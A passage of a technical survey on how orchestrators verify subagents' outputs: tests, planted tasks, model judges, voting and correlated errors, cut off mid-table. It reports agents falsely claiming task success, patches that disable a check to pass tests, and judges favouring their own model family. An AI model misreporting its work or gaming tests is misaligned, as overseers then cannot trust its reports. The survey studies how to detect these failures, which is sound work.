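The systems, questions and scoring differed. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so they may compare a sentence with a source that the model never meant to cite for it. They also give no credit when the judge is uncertain. The range of 39% to 77% therefore doesn't mean that the remaining claims are false, and an engineer would have to measure the rate for their own system.

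A subagent can also improve its citation accuracy by citing less. *DeepTRACE* (2025) therefore measures thoroughness as well. In its worked example, sources support four of an answer's seven citations, which gives an accuracy of 57%. But the answer could have made ten supported citations, so its thoroughness is 40%.

### Known answers and planted tasks

Checking outputs against a known answer can reject correct ones when there are several good answers. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct. The code in 45 of them differed from the developers' own patch, so requiring an exact match would have rejected about a quarter of the correct patches.

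An orchestrator seldom knows the answer to a real subtask, because if it did, it would have no reason to delegate the subtask. Engineers can estimate the subagents' error rate by planting tasks with known answers among the real ones and counting how many the subagents get wrong.

The success rate on planted tasks applies to real work only if the planted tasks are about as difficult as the real ones. Suppose subagents get 95% of boards right for large companies and 60% for small foreign ones, and the real work is split evenly between the two. Their true success rate is 77.5%. If nine in ten planted tasks concern large companies, perhaps because those answers are easier to find, the measured rate will be 91.5%. An engineer who records the type of company can correct this by weighting the two rates to match the real work, but can't correct for differences they didn't record.

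Subagents also mustn't be able to tell planted tasks from real ones. A subagent that recognises a test may work more carefully on it, or may already know the answer. Public benchmarks are a poor source of planted tasks for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had selected with human reviewers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description hadn't asked for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

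Planted items can test the checker as well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with human reviewers in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 to correct for the reviewers' strictness. The planted patches were all good, so METR would have needed to plant patches with known faults to measure how often the maintainers accepted bad ones.

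### Writing the checks before the work starts

Many subtasks come without a test, but the orchestrator can write one when it plans the work. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called VeriMAP that does this. A strong model, the planner, splits the task into subtasks and names the values each one must return. It also writes checks for each subtask, either as Python code or as plain-language criteria for a model to judge. A weaker, cheaper model then does the subtasks without seeing the overall task.

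The output has to pass every check. If it fails any of them, the subagent gets the error message or the judge's explanation and tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner uses the record of the failure to write a new plan, and the work starts over.

In one competition problem, the subagents had to find a number that could never solve an equation. They returned both 2 and −2, although −2 always solves it. A general model judge given only that step's context accepted the answer. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to the step and written a Python check for it, and the check exposed the mistake.

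Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on questions about news articles (MultiHopRAG), two sets of programming tasks (HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (Olympiads). They compared it with a single agent that had the same tools and with two planning systems, one without checks and one with a general model judge. GPT-4.1 was both the planner and the single agent, and GPT-4o-mini did the subtasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

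| | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Planning, no checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Planning, general judge | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP came first on all five sets, with large gains over the general judge on the two hardest. Its lead over the single agent was often small. On BigCodeBench-Hard, it solved three more of the 74 test tasks. The results also depended on the planner. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP beat a single o3 agent by 9.8 points on the Olympiads, but on the news questions it scored 10 points below the system with a general judge. Most of its checks on those questions were plain-language criteria, which also relied on a model's judgement.

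The checks made many mistakes. On BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP accepted wrong results in 23.0% of cases, against 71.6% for the general judge, which apparently accepted everything. But VeriMAP also rejected correct solutions in 21.6% of cases, about half of its correct solutions. On the Olympiads, it accepted wrong results in 55.4% of cases. If these figures are shares of all tasks, as their size suggests, about 94% of its wrong answers on the Olympiads passed, along with 98% of its right ones. A right answer was then only about 1.04 times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

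VeriMAP can still benefit from these checks because it retries until the output passes. The checks catch some mistakes, and the wrong answers that remain are mostly ones they can't detect. An orchestrator therefore learns almost nothing from seeing the final answer pass, even if the checks improved it.

### Tests that accept wrong work

The main objection to relying on references is that they are often faulty. Researchers have scrutinized SWE-bench more than most benchmarks and have found many wrong patches that pass its tests.

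Wang and colleagues studied 877 passing patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench, which runs only the test files that the developers changed for the original fix. When they ran all of the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. They then used model-written tests to look for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, and found such inputs for 260 patches. In one case, a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates in one mode. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, so the program then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

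A patch that differs from the developers' fix can still be correct, because the original problem may allow several solutions. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) got a higher figure in *SWE-ABS* by having a model write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 leading agents' patches that had passed the original tests. For example, one task required a program to convert a password to text, but the original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. An earlier attempt to strengthen the tests had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. The number of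 wrong patches found therefore depends heavily on the tests, and some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct.

An orchestrator can't assume that a patch that passes its tests is ready to use, because human reviewers apply broader standards. METR found that maintainers would not merge about half of the agents' passing patches, even after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were. Some of these patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

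### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mainly examined the opposite error, in which tests reject correct solutions. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the description. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. Including miscellaneous problems, 59.4% of the 138 tasks were flawed.

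That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that its model often failed. But those flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the full 500. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these broken, and human engineers found 249. In this audit, OpenAI counted both kinds of error. Some tests were too strict or enforced requirements missing from the task description, while others covered so little that an incomplete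 fix could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group examined the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both could have missed flaws there.

Making tests stricter can catch more wrong patches but also cause correct ones to fail. When Yu and colleagues checked their strengthened tests by hand, they found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' own patch. They corrected these tests before reporting their main results.

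METR found far fewer wrong rejections than OpenAI's audit did. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because weaker agents mostly fail when their work is wrong, whereas a strong model solves most of the sound tasks, so the ones it still fails tend to be flawed.

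When a test sometimes rejects correct outputs, the share of its rejections that are mistakes grows as subagents become more accurate. Suppose a test catches every wrong output but also rejects 5% of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 outputs are correct, 15 of the test's 715 rejections are mistakes, or about 2%. If 950 are correct, about 48 of its 98 rejections are mistakes, or nearly half. An orchestrator with good subagents should therefore check why a test failed before sending the work back. If the test requires something that the brief didn't mention, the orchestrator should correct the test or the brief.

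### Subtasks without a reference

For some subtasks, there is nothing to check the output against while the system is running. A forecast can't be checked until the event happens. A new explanation of some data may have no source to compare it with, and the experiment that would test it may take months.

Claims that something doesn't exist are also hard to check. One filing can confirm that Ms Lindqvist is a director, but no single document confirms that a subagent has found every company she advises. Another search may turn up a company the subagent missed, but finding no others doesn't prove that the list is complete.

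Other subtasks lack a reference because nobody has specified what a correct result is. A request for the "most important" risks facing a company or for a balanced summary doesn't define "important" or "balanced". Even in programming, Wang and colleagues couldn't judge 51 of their 77 cases with the developers' own fix available, partly because the original descriptions were vague.

Such work often contains parts that can be checked. If a subagent predicts a company's sales, the orchestrator can compare last year's figures with the accounts and rerun the calculation. But it has no source or known answer to check the assumption that sales will keep growing at the same rate.

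## How well do language models judge outputs without a reference answer?

An orchestrator with no test, source or known answer can still ask a language model whether a subagent's output looks right. This model is called a model judge, and judging without a reference answer is called reference-free evaluation. The judge may be the orchestrator itself or a separate model. It usually gets the task and the output, and sometimes the trace.

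### Four ways to set up a judge

A judge can score an output against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, but good rubrics are hard to write. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of a judge for agents that use web browsers, and attributes about half of the judge's improvement to better rubrics. Early rubrics contained requirements that weren't in the task, or took off points several times for one mistake. When a single model call wrote the rubric and did the scoring, the model tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. The final version therefore writes the rubric from the task alone, before the judge sees any of the agent's work.

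A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. It then doesn't have to score each output on a scale, but both outputs could be wrong. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites early studies showing that the order and length of the outputs can also sway the choice.

A step-by-step judge assesses each part of the agent's trace, which can show where a run went wrong and whether the agent was to blame. Rosset and colleagues' system gives an agent full marks for its process if it finds the right product but can't get past a login page, even though the user doesn't get the product. An orchestrator that knows the login page was the obstacle won't waste another attempt on it.

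Finally, a judge with tools can find its own reference by opening files, querying a database or searching the web before it decides. Its verdict is then closer to the checks against sources and system states described earlier than to an opinion.

### When judging is easier than doing the work

Judging an answer is easier than producing one when the answer is quick to check. Finding a number that solves an equation may take many attempts, but checking a given number takes only one substitution. A judge can also easily notice that a report covers nine companies when the brief asked for ten.

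Judging an output is about as hard as producing it when the judge would have to repeat the work, for example to confirm that a list of companies is complete. A stronger model may not help if the judge can't see the decisive evidence. For example, no judge can tell from the message "your refund has been processed" alone whether the refund was issued.

*OpenComputer* (2026) shows how missing evidence can make a model judge less accurate. On 120 tasks in desktop programs, hard-coded checks of the programs' state matched human verdicts on 113, while a model judge that looked at screenshots matched them on 95. A screenshot of a terminal, for example, shows only the last part of the output, so the judge has to guess the rest.

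### How often agents claim success falsely

False success, in which an agent says it completed a task but didn't, is hard for a judge to detect because only the state of the system shows the failure. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how common false success is and whether judges notice it.

Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records. Software compares the records with the expected result. Of 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message and found 616 false successes, 753 admitted failures and 361 unclear cases. A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

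The second source was AppWorld, where coding agents work with simulated personal apps such as email and payments. These agents write "success" or "fail" into a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on wording. Advani used 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, all from two of the four agent designs, because the other two never wrote "fail".

| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
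|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

These are shares of failures. Among all airline and retail runs, including the successful ones, about one in ten was a false success.

In telecom, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which may have kept agents from falsely claiming success. But telecom was the only setting where the customer could do this, and it differed from the rest in other ways, so Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. The share of failures that were false successes also varied with the agent's model. On tau2-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

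### Whether judges notice

Advani gave about 300 of the tau2-bench runs to five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini). Each judge worked under five conditions: the whole run, the run without the agent's last message, the run without any of the agent's prose, the whole run with a checklist, and the whole run with instructions to go turn by turn.

The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's last message, separated false from true successes with an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Three of the judges also got the official task specification, including the list of expected actions, which is close to having a reference. Even with the specification, Sonnet reached only 0.63.

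Simple trained classifiers did much better. They count words and two-word phrases, give less weight to those that appear in many runs, and learn from labelled runs which words and phrases go with false success. Such a classifier scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. In AppWorld, a version that used the sequence of program calls scored 0.95, compared with 0.54 for the best judge.

The AppWorld comparison is unfair to the judges, though. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed the task, but tested whether their answers separated false successes from admitted failures. Both are failures, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score 0.5. The classifier had learned to tell the two groups apart. The judges also saw only the names of the calls, not their contents or results.

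Advani also reports that if people can review the most suspicious 10% of runs, the tau2-bench classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison has a similar problem, because the published precision and recall imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, against about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of runs can find at most about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is better evidence, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

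### Why the judges accepted false claims

According to Advani, judges respond to signs of completion, which false successes also show. On tau2-bench, three judges rated runs with confident closing language, such as "has been successfully", 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete on a scale from 0 to 1 than runs in which the agent admitted failure. The gap appeared regardless of the actual outcome.

A small experiment tested the explanation more directly by having GPT-4o rewrite the last message of failed runs, so that an honest "I'm unable to process this refund" became a confident report of success. The rest of each run stayed the same. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%). Confident wording can therefore mislead a judge by itself, but most verdicts didn't change. Removing the last message improved Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64,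 so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

AppWorld agents write no closing message. Advani suggests that judges of these agents took a long and varied series of actions as a sign of success, but gives less direct evidence for this.

The study is a workshop paper, and its judges are well behind the best models of late 2026. The AppWorld agents are even older and include GPT-4 Turbo. None of the judges could look at the database, so the results are stronger evidence against asking a model to reread a transcript than against judges in general.

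A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. Half of the runs it flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. Such a classifier could suit a company that handles thousands of similar refunds, but an orchestrator that creates new subtasks for every question will rarely have the data to train one.

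### Stronger judges

The Universal Verifier, built by Rosset and colleagues, uses GPT-5.2 and looks at evidence more selectively. After writing the rubric, it rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the work twice, once from the agent's record of its actions and once with the screenshots, so that invented claims show up as a difference between the scores. It then looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra warranty in the shopping cart, and finally decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

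On 140 runs labelled by the researchers' own experts, the judge accepted 1% of the failures. The researchers had used these runs to develop the judge, so 1% probably understates how often it accepts failures. On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, it accepted 8% of the failures and 69% of the successes. A successful run was therefore about 8.6 times as likely to pass as a failed one, which makes the judge's approval useful evidence of success. But the judge rejected almost a third of the successful runs in each set, so an orchestrator that repeated all rejected work would repeat a lot of good work.

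The judge agreed with the outside annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. After seeing the judge's reasons, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have missed those failures at first or deferred to the judge. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small model whose mistakes may be easier to spot than a stronger agent's.

A newer model doesn't automatically make a better judge. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an older judge, the judge mostly became stricter. In the 140 runs, it accepted 10% of failures, down from 45%, but rejected 44% of successes, up from 24%.

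Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with a simpler design in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, which studies agents that operate phones. They tested six judge designs with five models on 931 human-labelled runs, and the judges were right 76% to 91% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 90.9%, with a plain set of instructions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. For comparison, pairs of human annotators initially agreed on 88.4% of verdicts. Among the four strongest designs, the choice of model affected accuracy more than the choice of design.

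This seems to conflict with Rosset and colleagues, who credit their design rather than the model. But neither group tested the other's judges, and Rosset and colleagues prioritized avoiding false acceptances over overall accuracy.

### What tools add to a judge

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models as judges with and without tools. The models judged 516 runs covering web research, files and databases, and office programs. For all but web research, the researchers restored the final state of each run so that the judge could inspect it.

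| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools added about 13 points for both models, with the largest gains in office programs. They didn't fully make up for a weaker model, since Gemini 3 Pro without tools beat GPT-5 mini with them. The scores are also less impressive than they may look, because a judge that accepted everything would get an F1 of 67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort but 73.8 at high effort. Allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of tool use did improve its judging.

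A judge with tools can also decline to answer. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes one that explores the application before it writes its checks. On a set of Android tasks, it gave a verdict in 82% of cases and was right in 95.1% of those. When undecided cases were counted as failed tasks, its accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 78.4% for a judge that only looked at screenshots. An orchestrator could use such a judge to settle most cases and send the undecided ones to a person or a more intensive check.

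Code can also collect the evidence and leave the verdict to a model. *Agent World Model* (2026) used verdicts as rewards for training agents. Agents learned best when the model judging them received a list of changes to the database, and worst when it judged without that list. Verdicts from code alone gave results in between, because code sometimes failed good work when the environment malfunctioned.

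These results help explain the poor scores in Advani's study. A judge that looks up the refund doesn't have to infer from the agent's tone whether it exists. A judge without access to the system can still compare individual claims with a trace, as Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector does, which is a narrower task than giving one verdict on a whole run.

### When the judge and the subagent are the same model

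In many systems, the judge is the same model as the subagent or comes from the same family. Such a judge may show self-preference, scoring outputs from its own model or family higher than their quality deserves. This bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own outputs because they are better.

Recent measurements disagree about how common it is:

| Source | Judges | Finding |
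|---|---|---|
| *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5 | All four favoured their own family, GPT-5 much less than the others |
| *GAUGE* (2026) | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Opus favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points out of 7, relative to GPT-5.5 |
| *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) | 20 models | 8 favoured their own outputs, 9 favoured other models' outputs, 3 were close to neutral |
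| *CAREBench* (2026) | Several frontier models | No strong pattern of self-preference |

The study of 20 models compared outputs of equal quality, which makes it harder to mistake real merit for bias. Among those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own outputs. An engineer therefore can't assume whether a judge will favor or disfavor its own outputs, and has to measure the bias for each judge they use.

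In *GAUGE*, Opus scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and this gap was 0.75 points larger than the gap between the two judges' scores for other agents. The difference doesn't show how much Opus overrated Claude agents and how much GPT-5.5 underrated them. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

The effect of self-preference depends on how the orchestrator uses the scores. If all its subagents run on one model, an equal bonus doesn't change how their outputs rank, but it lets more bad outputs pass a fixed acceptance threshold. If the orchestrator is choosing between outputs from different models, the bonus can decide the winner. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges of image descriptions and similar outputs, found that giving the judge a reference significantly affected self-preference in most cases.

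Shared blind spots are a separate problem and probably do more harm to accuracy. If a subagent misreads a filing and reports that an ordinary member of the audit committee is its chair, a judge based on the same model may misread the filing in the same way and accept the mistake, even if it doesn't favour the subagent. This may explain the leniency towards similar models that *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports.

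Using a judge from another model family helps but doesn't remove the problem. Wang and colleagues found 48 phone runs that at least four of five judge designs got wrong with GPT-5 mini as the judge, and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On these runs, GPT-5 mini mostly rejected good work, while Qwen mostly accepted bad work. Even so, 22 runs were on both lists, compared with about four expected if the two models' failures were independent (calculated from the published counts). Of those 22, 17 were failed runs that both models accepted. A common cause was a final screen that looked right even though the answer was wrong. Some of these runs may have been ambiguous, but an orchestrator would still get two mistaken approvals.

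### Using a judge to decide what to redo

An orchestrator can use a judge's verdicts to plan its next steps. *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes VMAO, a market research system that does this.

A planner splits the question into sub-questions, notes which depend on the answers to others, and writes criteria for a complete answer to each sub-question. Subagents work on the independent sub-questions in parallel. A verifier reads each result, scores its completeness from 0 to 1, and lists missing aspects and contradictions. It also recommends accepting the result, retrying or escalating. The system retries weak sub-questions, adds new ones to fill gaps, and keeps earlier findings to merge with the new ones.

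In the paper's example, the verifier marked two of five results as complete after the first round. The system retried the other three and added two sub-questions. After the second round, six of seven were complete, which was above the 80% threshold, so the system wrote the answer. It also stops when another round would bring less than 5% improvement, after three rounds, after a million tokens, or when it has high confidence in a half-complete set of results. For more than three quarters of the real questions, it stopped because of diminishing returns or a limit on rounds or tokens, so stopping doesn't mean that the verifier had marked enough results as complete.

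On 25 questions, VMAO averaged 4.2 out of 5 for completeness and 4.1 for source quality, compared with 3.1 and 2.6 for a single agent. It used 850,000 tokens per question on average, against 100,000 for the single agent.

The verifier mainly checks whether the subagents answered the question, so a complete but false answer can score well. For example, if a subagent reports in detail that satisfaction fell because of longer waiting times, the verifier may give the result 0.9 even if waiting times had nothing to do with it. The system doesn't recheck results it has marked complete, so the mistake would stay. The list of contradictions comes closest to checking whether findings are true, but it can help only when two findings conflict.

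Zhang and colleagues measured completeness because questions like these have no single correct answer. They didn't test the verifier separately, so the gains could have come from the extra rounds of work rather than from the verifier's judgement. The subagents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 was the verifier and also scored the final answers, and human experts then reviewed the scores and changed fewer than 15% of them. Most of the follow-up tasks were retries, which suggests that the verifier was useful mainly for detecting failed searches and thin results.

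### Whether a verifier is worth its cost

A verifier that sends work back can lower accuracy, because it also rejects correct results. In the earlier example of a check on 1,000 claims, 22% of the rejected claims were true, so replacing them all helps only if more than 22% of the replacements are true. If better subagents got 950 of the claims right, that threshold would rise to about 58%. The rejected claims are also likely to be the difficult ones, so subagents may get fewer of them right than usual.

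The orchestrator also has to compare the verifier with other uses of the same tokens, such as a longer run by one agent. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1, on ten sets of reasoning, programming and search tasks. The table shows averages over three runs of 3,302 tasks.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens relative to the single agent |
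|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' instructions, beat the single agent overall. The systems most relevant to verification are those whose agents discuss or criticise each other's answers. In LLM-Debate, several agents propose answers and debate them, and in ChatEval, agents with different roles discuss the task. Both were less accurate overall than the single agent and used more tokens.

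Discussion between agents can make answers worse. Fu and colleagues used ChatEval's records to compare the first and final answers to 371 school mathematics problems. Discussion turned 36 right answers wrong and only 6 wrong answers right. In one example, the agents' responses still contained the correct answer, but it was lost before the final output. An orchestrator can limit such losses by keeping the original answer unless the verifier finds a specific error.

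ChatEval beat a single agent by 22 points on a test of following instructions, but it solved only 4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with the single agent's 49%. One reason may be that an agent can easily see whether another agent's text follows instructions, but may have to solve a hard problem again to check a solution.

The results also depended on the tasks and the model. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, Jarvis answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 38% for the single agent, and used fewer tokens. With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, all six systems did worse than the single agent. These were single runs on 165 questions, so small differences are weak evidence.

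Fu and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of a verifier agent, and they gave the systems the same step limits rather than the same number of tokens. Their comparison therefore can't show whether a verifier raises accuracy for the same number of tokens. VMAO's results can't show this either, because its single agent wasn't given 850,000 tokens. In the VeriMAP tests described earlier, the planning system with a general judge still did worse than a single agent on four of the five sets of tasks.

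For now, a verifier is more likely to be worth using when it can obtain evidence that the subagent lacked or ignored, as the judges with tools did. An engineer can test whether one helps in a particular system by running the same tasks with the verifier and with a single agent that has the same token budget, then counting how many wrong answers each fixes and how many right answers each loses. If a model judge does the counting, the counts need to be corrected for its error rates, using a sample that people have checked.

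## What does agreement between subagents show?

When an orchestrator has no reference answer, it can give the same subtask to several subagents and compare their answers. If three of them report that Ms Lindqvist joined the board in 2021, the claim looks more reliable than if only one does. How much more reliable depends on how likely the subagents were to make the same mistake.

### Repeated sampling, voting and semantic entropy

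Language models usually choose each word fragment partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Self-consistency, a method from 2023, uses this variation by having a model work through a question several times and taking the most common final answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports that this originally raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K by 17.9 points.

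Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or options, but "director since 2021" and "she joined the board in 2021" are different strings of text with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, solves this by putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then measures how scattered the answers are:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

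Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Eight answers with the same meaning give 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and eight different meanings give 2.08. A high value suggests that the model is making up its answer.

Both methods measure how stable an answer is, not whether it is true. A model that learned the wrong year may give that year every time, and the semantic entropy will be 0. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, in rough numerical estimates, the errors left in a model's repeated samples were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03) once the researchers subtracted its average answer to the question. More samples therefore average out the random scatter but do not reduce the model's average error on that question.

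Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often unanimous answers are wrong in a medical system that samples eight answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. Counting votes could not identify the 100, because all 746 had the same count. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. So even with the same model, whether a unanimous answer was probably correct depended on the question set.

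### Two answerers with shared errors

Suppose two subagents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. If they share some of their errors, both might be right on 72% and both wrong on 12%, with each still right on 80%.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
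| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| They disagree | 32% | 16% |
| They agree | 68% | 84% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 94.1% | 85.7% |

Subagents that share errors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. When errors are independent, agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds that the answer is right from 4:1 to 16:1. With the shared errors in the table, the ratio is 1.5, and the odds rise to 6:1.

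Disagreement also becomes less useful for finding mistakes when subagents share errors. One subagent is wrong on 20% of questions. If errors are independent, the other contradicts it on four-fifths of those mistakes. With the shared errors, the other contradicts it on only two-fifths, and the remaining three-fifths pass as agreed answers.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random.

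These rates matter because two wrong answers support each other only if they match. Suppose the subagents that are both wrong on 12% of questions now answer questions with four options. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer on 7.2% of all questions, and an agreed answer is right 90.9% of the time. That is higher than their 85.7% on yes-or-no questions, but lower than the 94.1% for independent yes-or-no answers.

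Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models sold under different brands may also be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

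Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

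The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option. For the yes-or-no example with shared errors, it reduces to (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, compared with 0 if the errors were independent.

The models in both studies are now old, but a newer test found even stronger overlap in errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.5 in the two-answerer example. Frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges within Google's Gemini family.

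Mistakes in the answer key could inflate these figures, because two judges that are both right would count as sharing an error. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling mistakes made little difference for a group of weaker judges, but a few bad labels could explain more of the overlap between judges that are wrong on only 8% of pairs.

### How many independent votes a group is worth

A common way to express this loss is the effective number of votes, where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

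effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, nine votes count as 1.8 independent votes, and adding more votes can never raise the count above 2. The table applies the formula to measured correlations, including those in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

| Source | Votes | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
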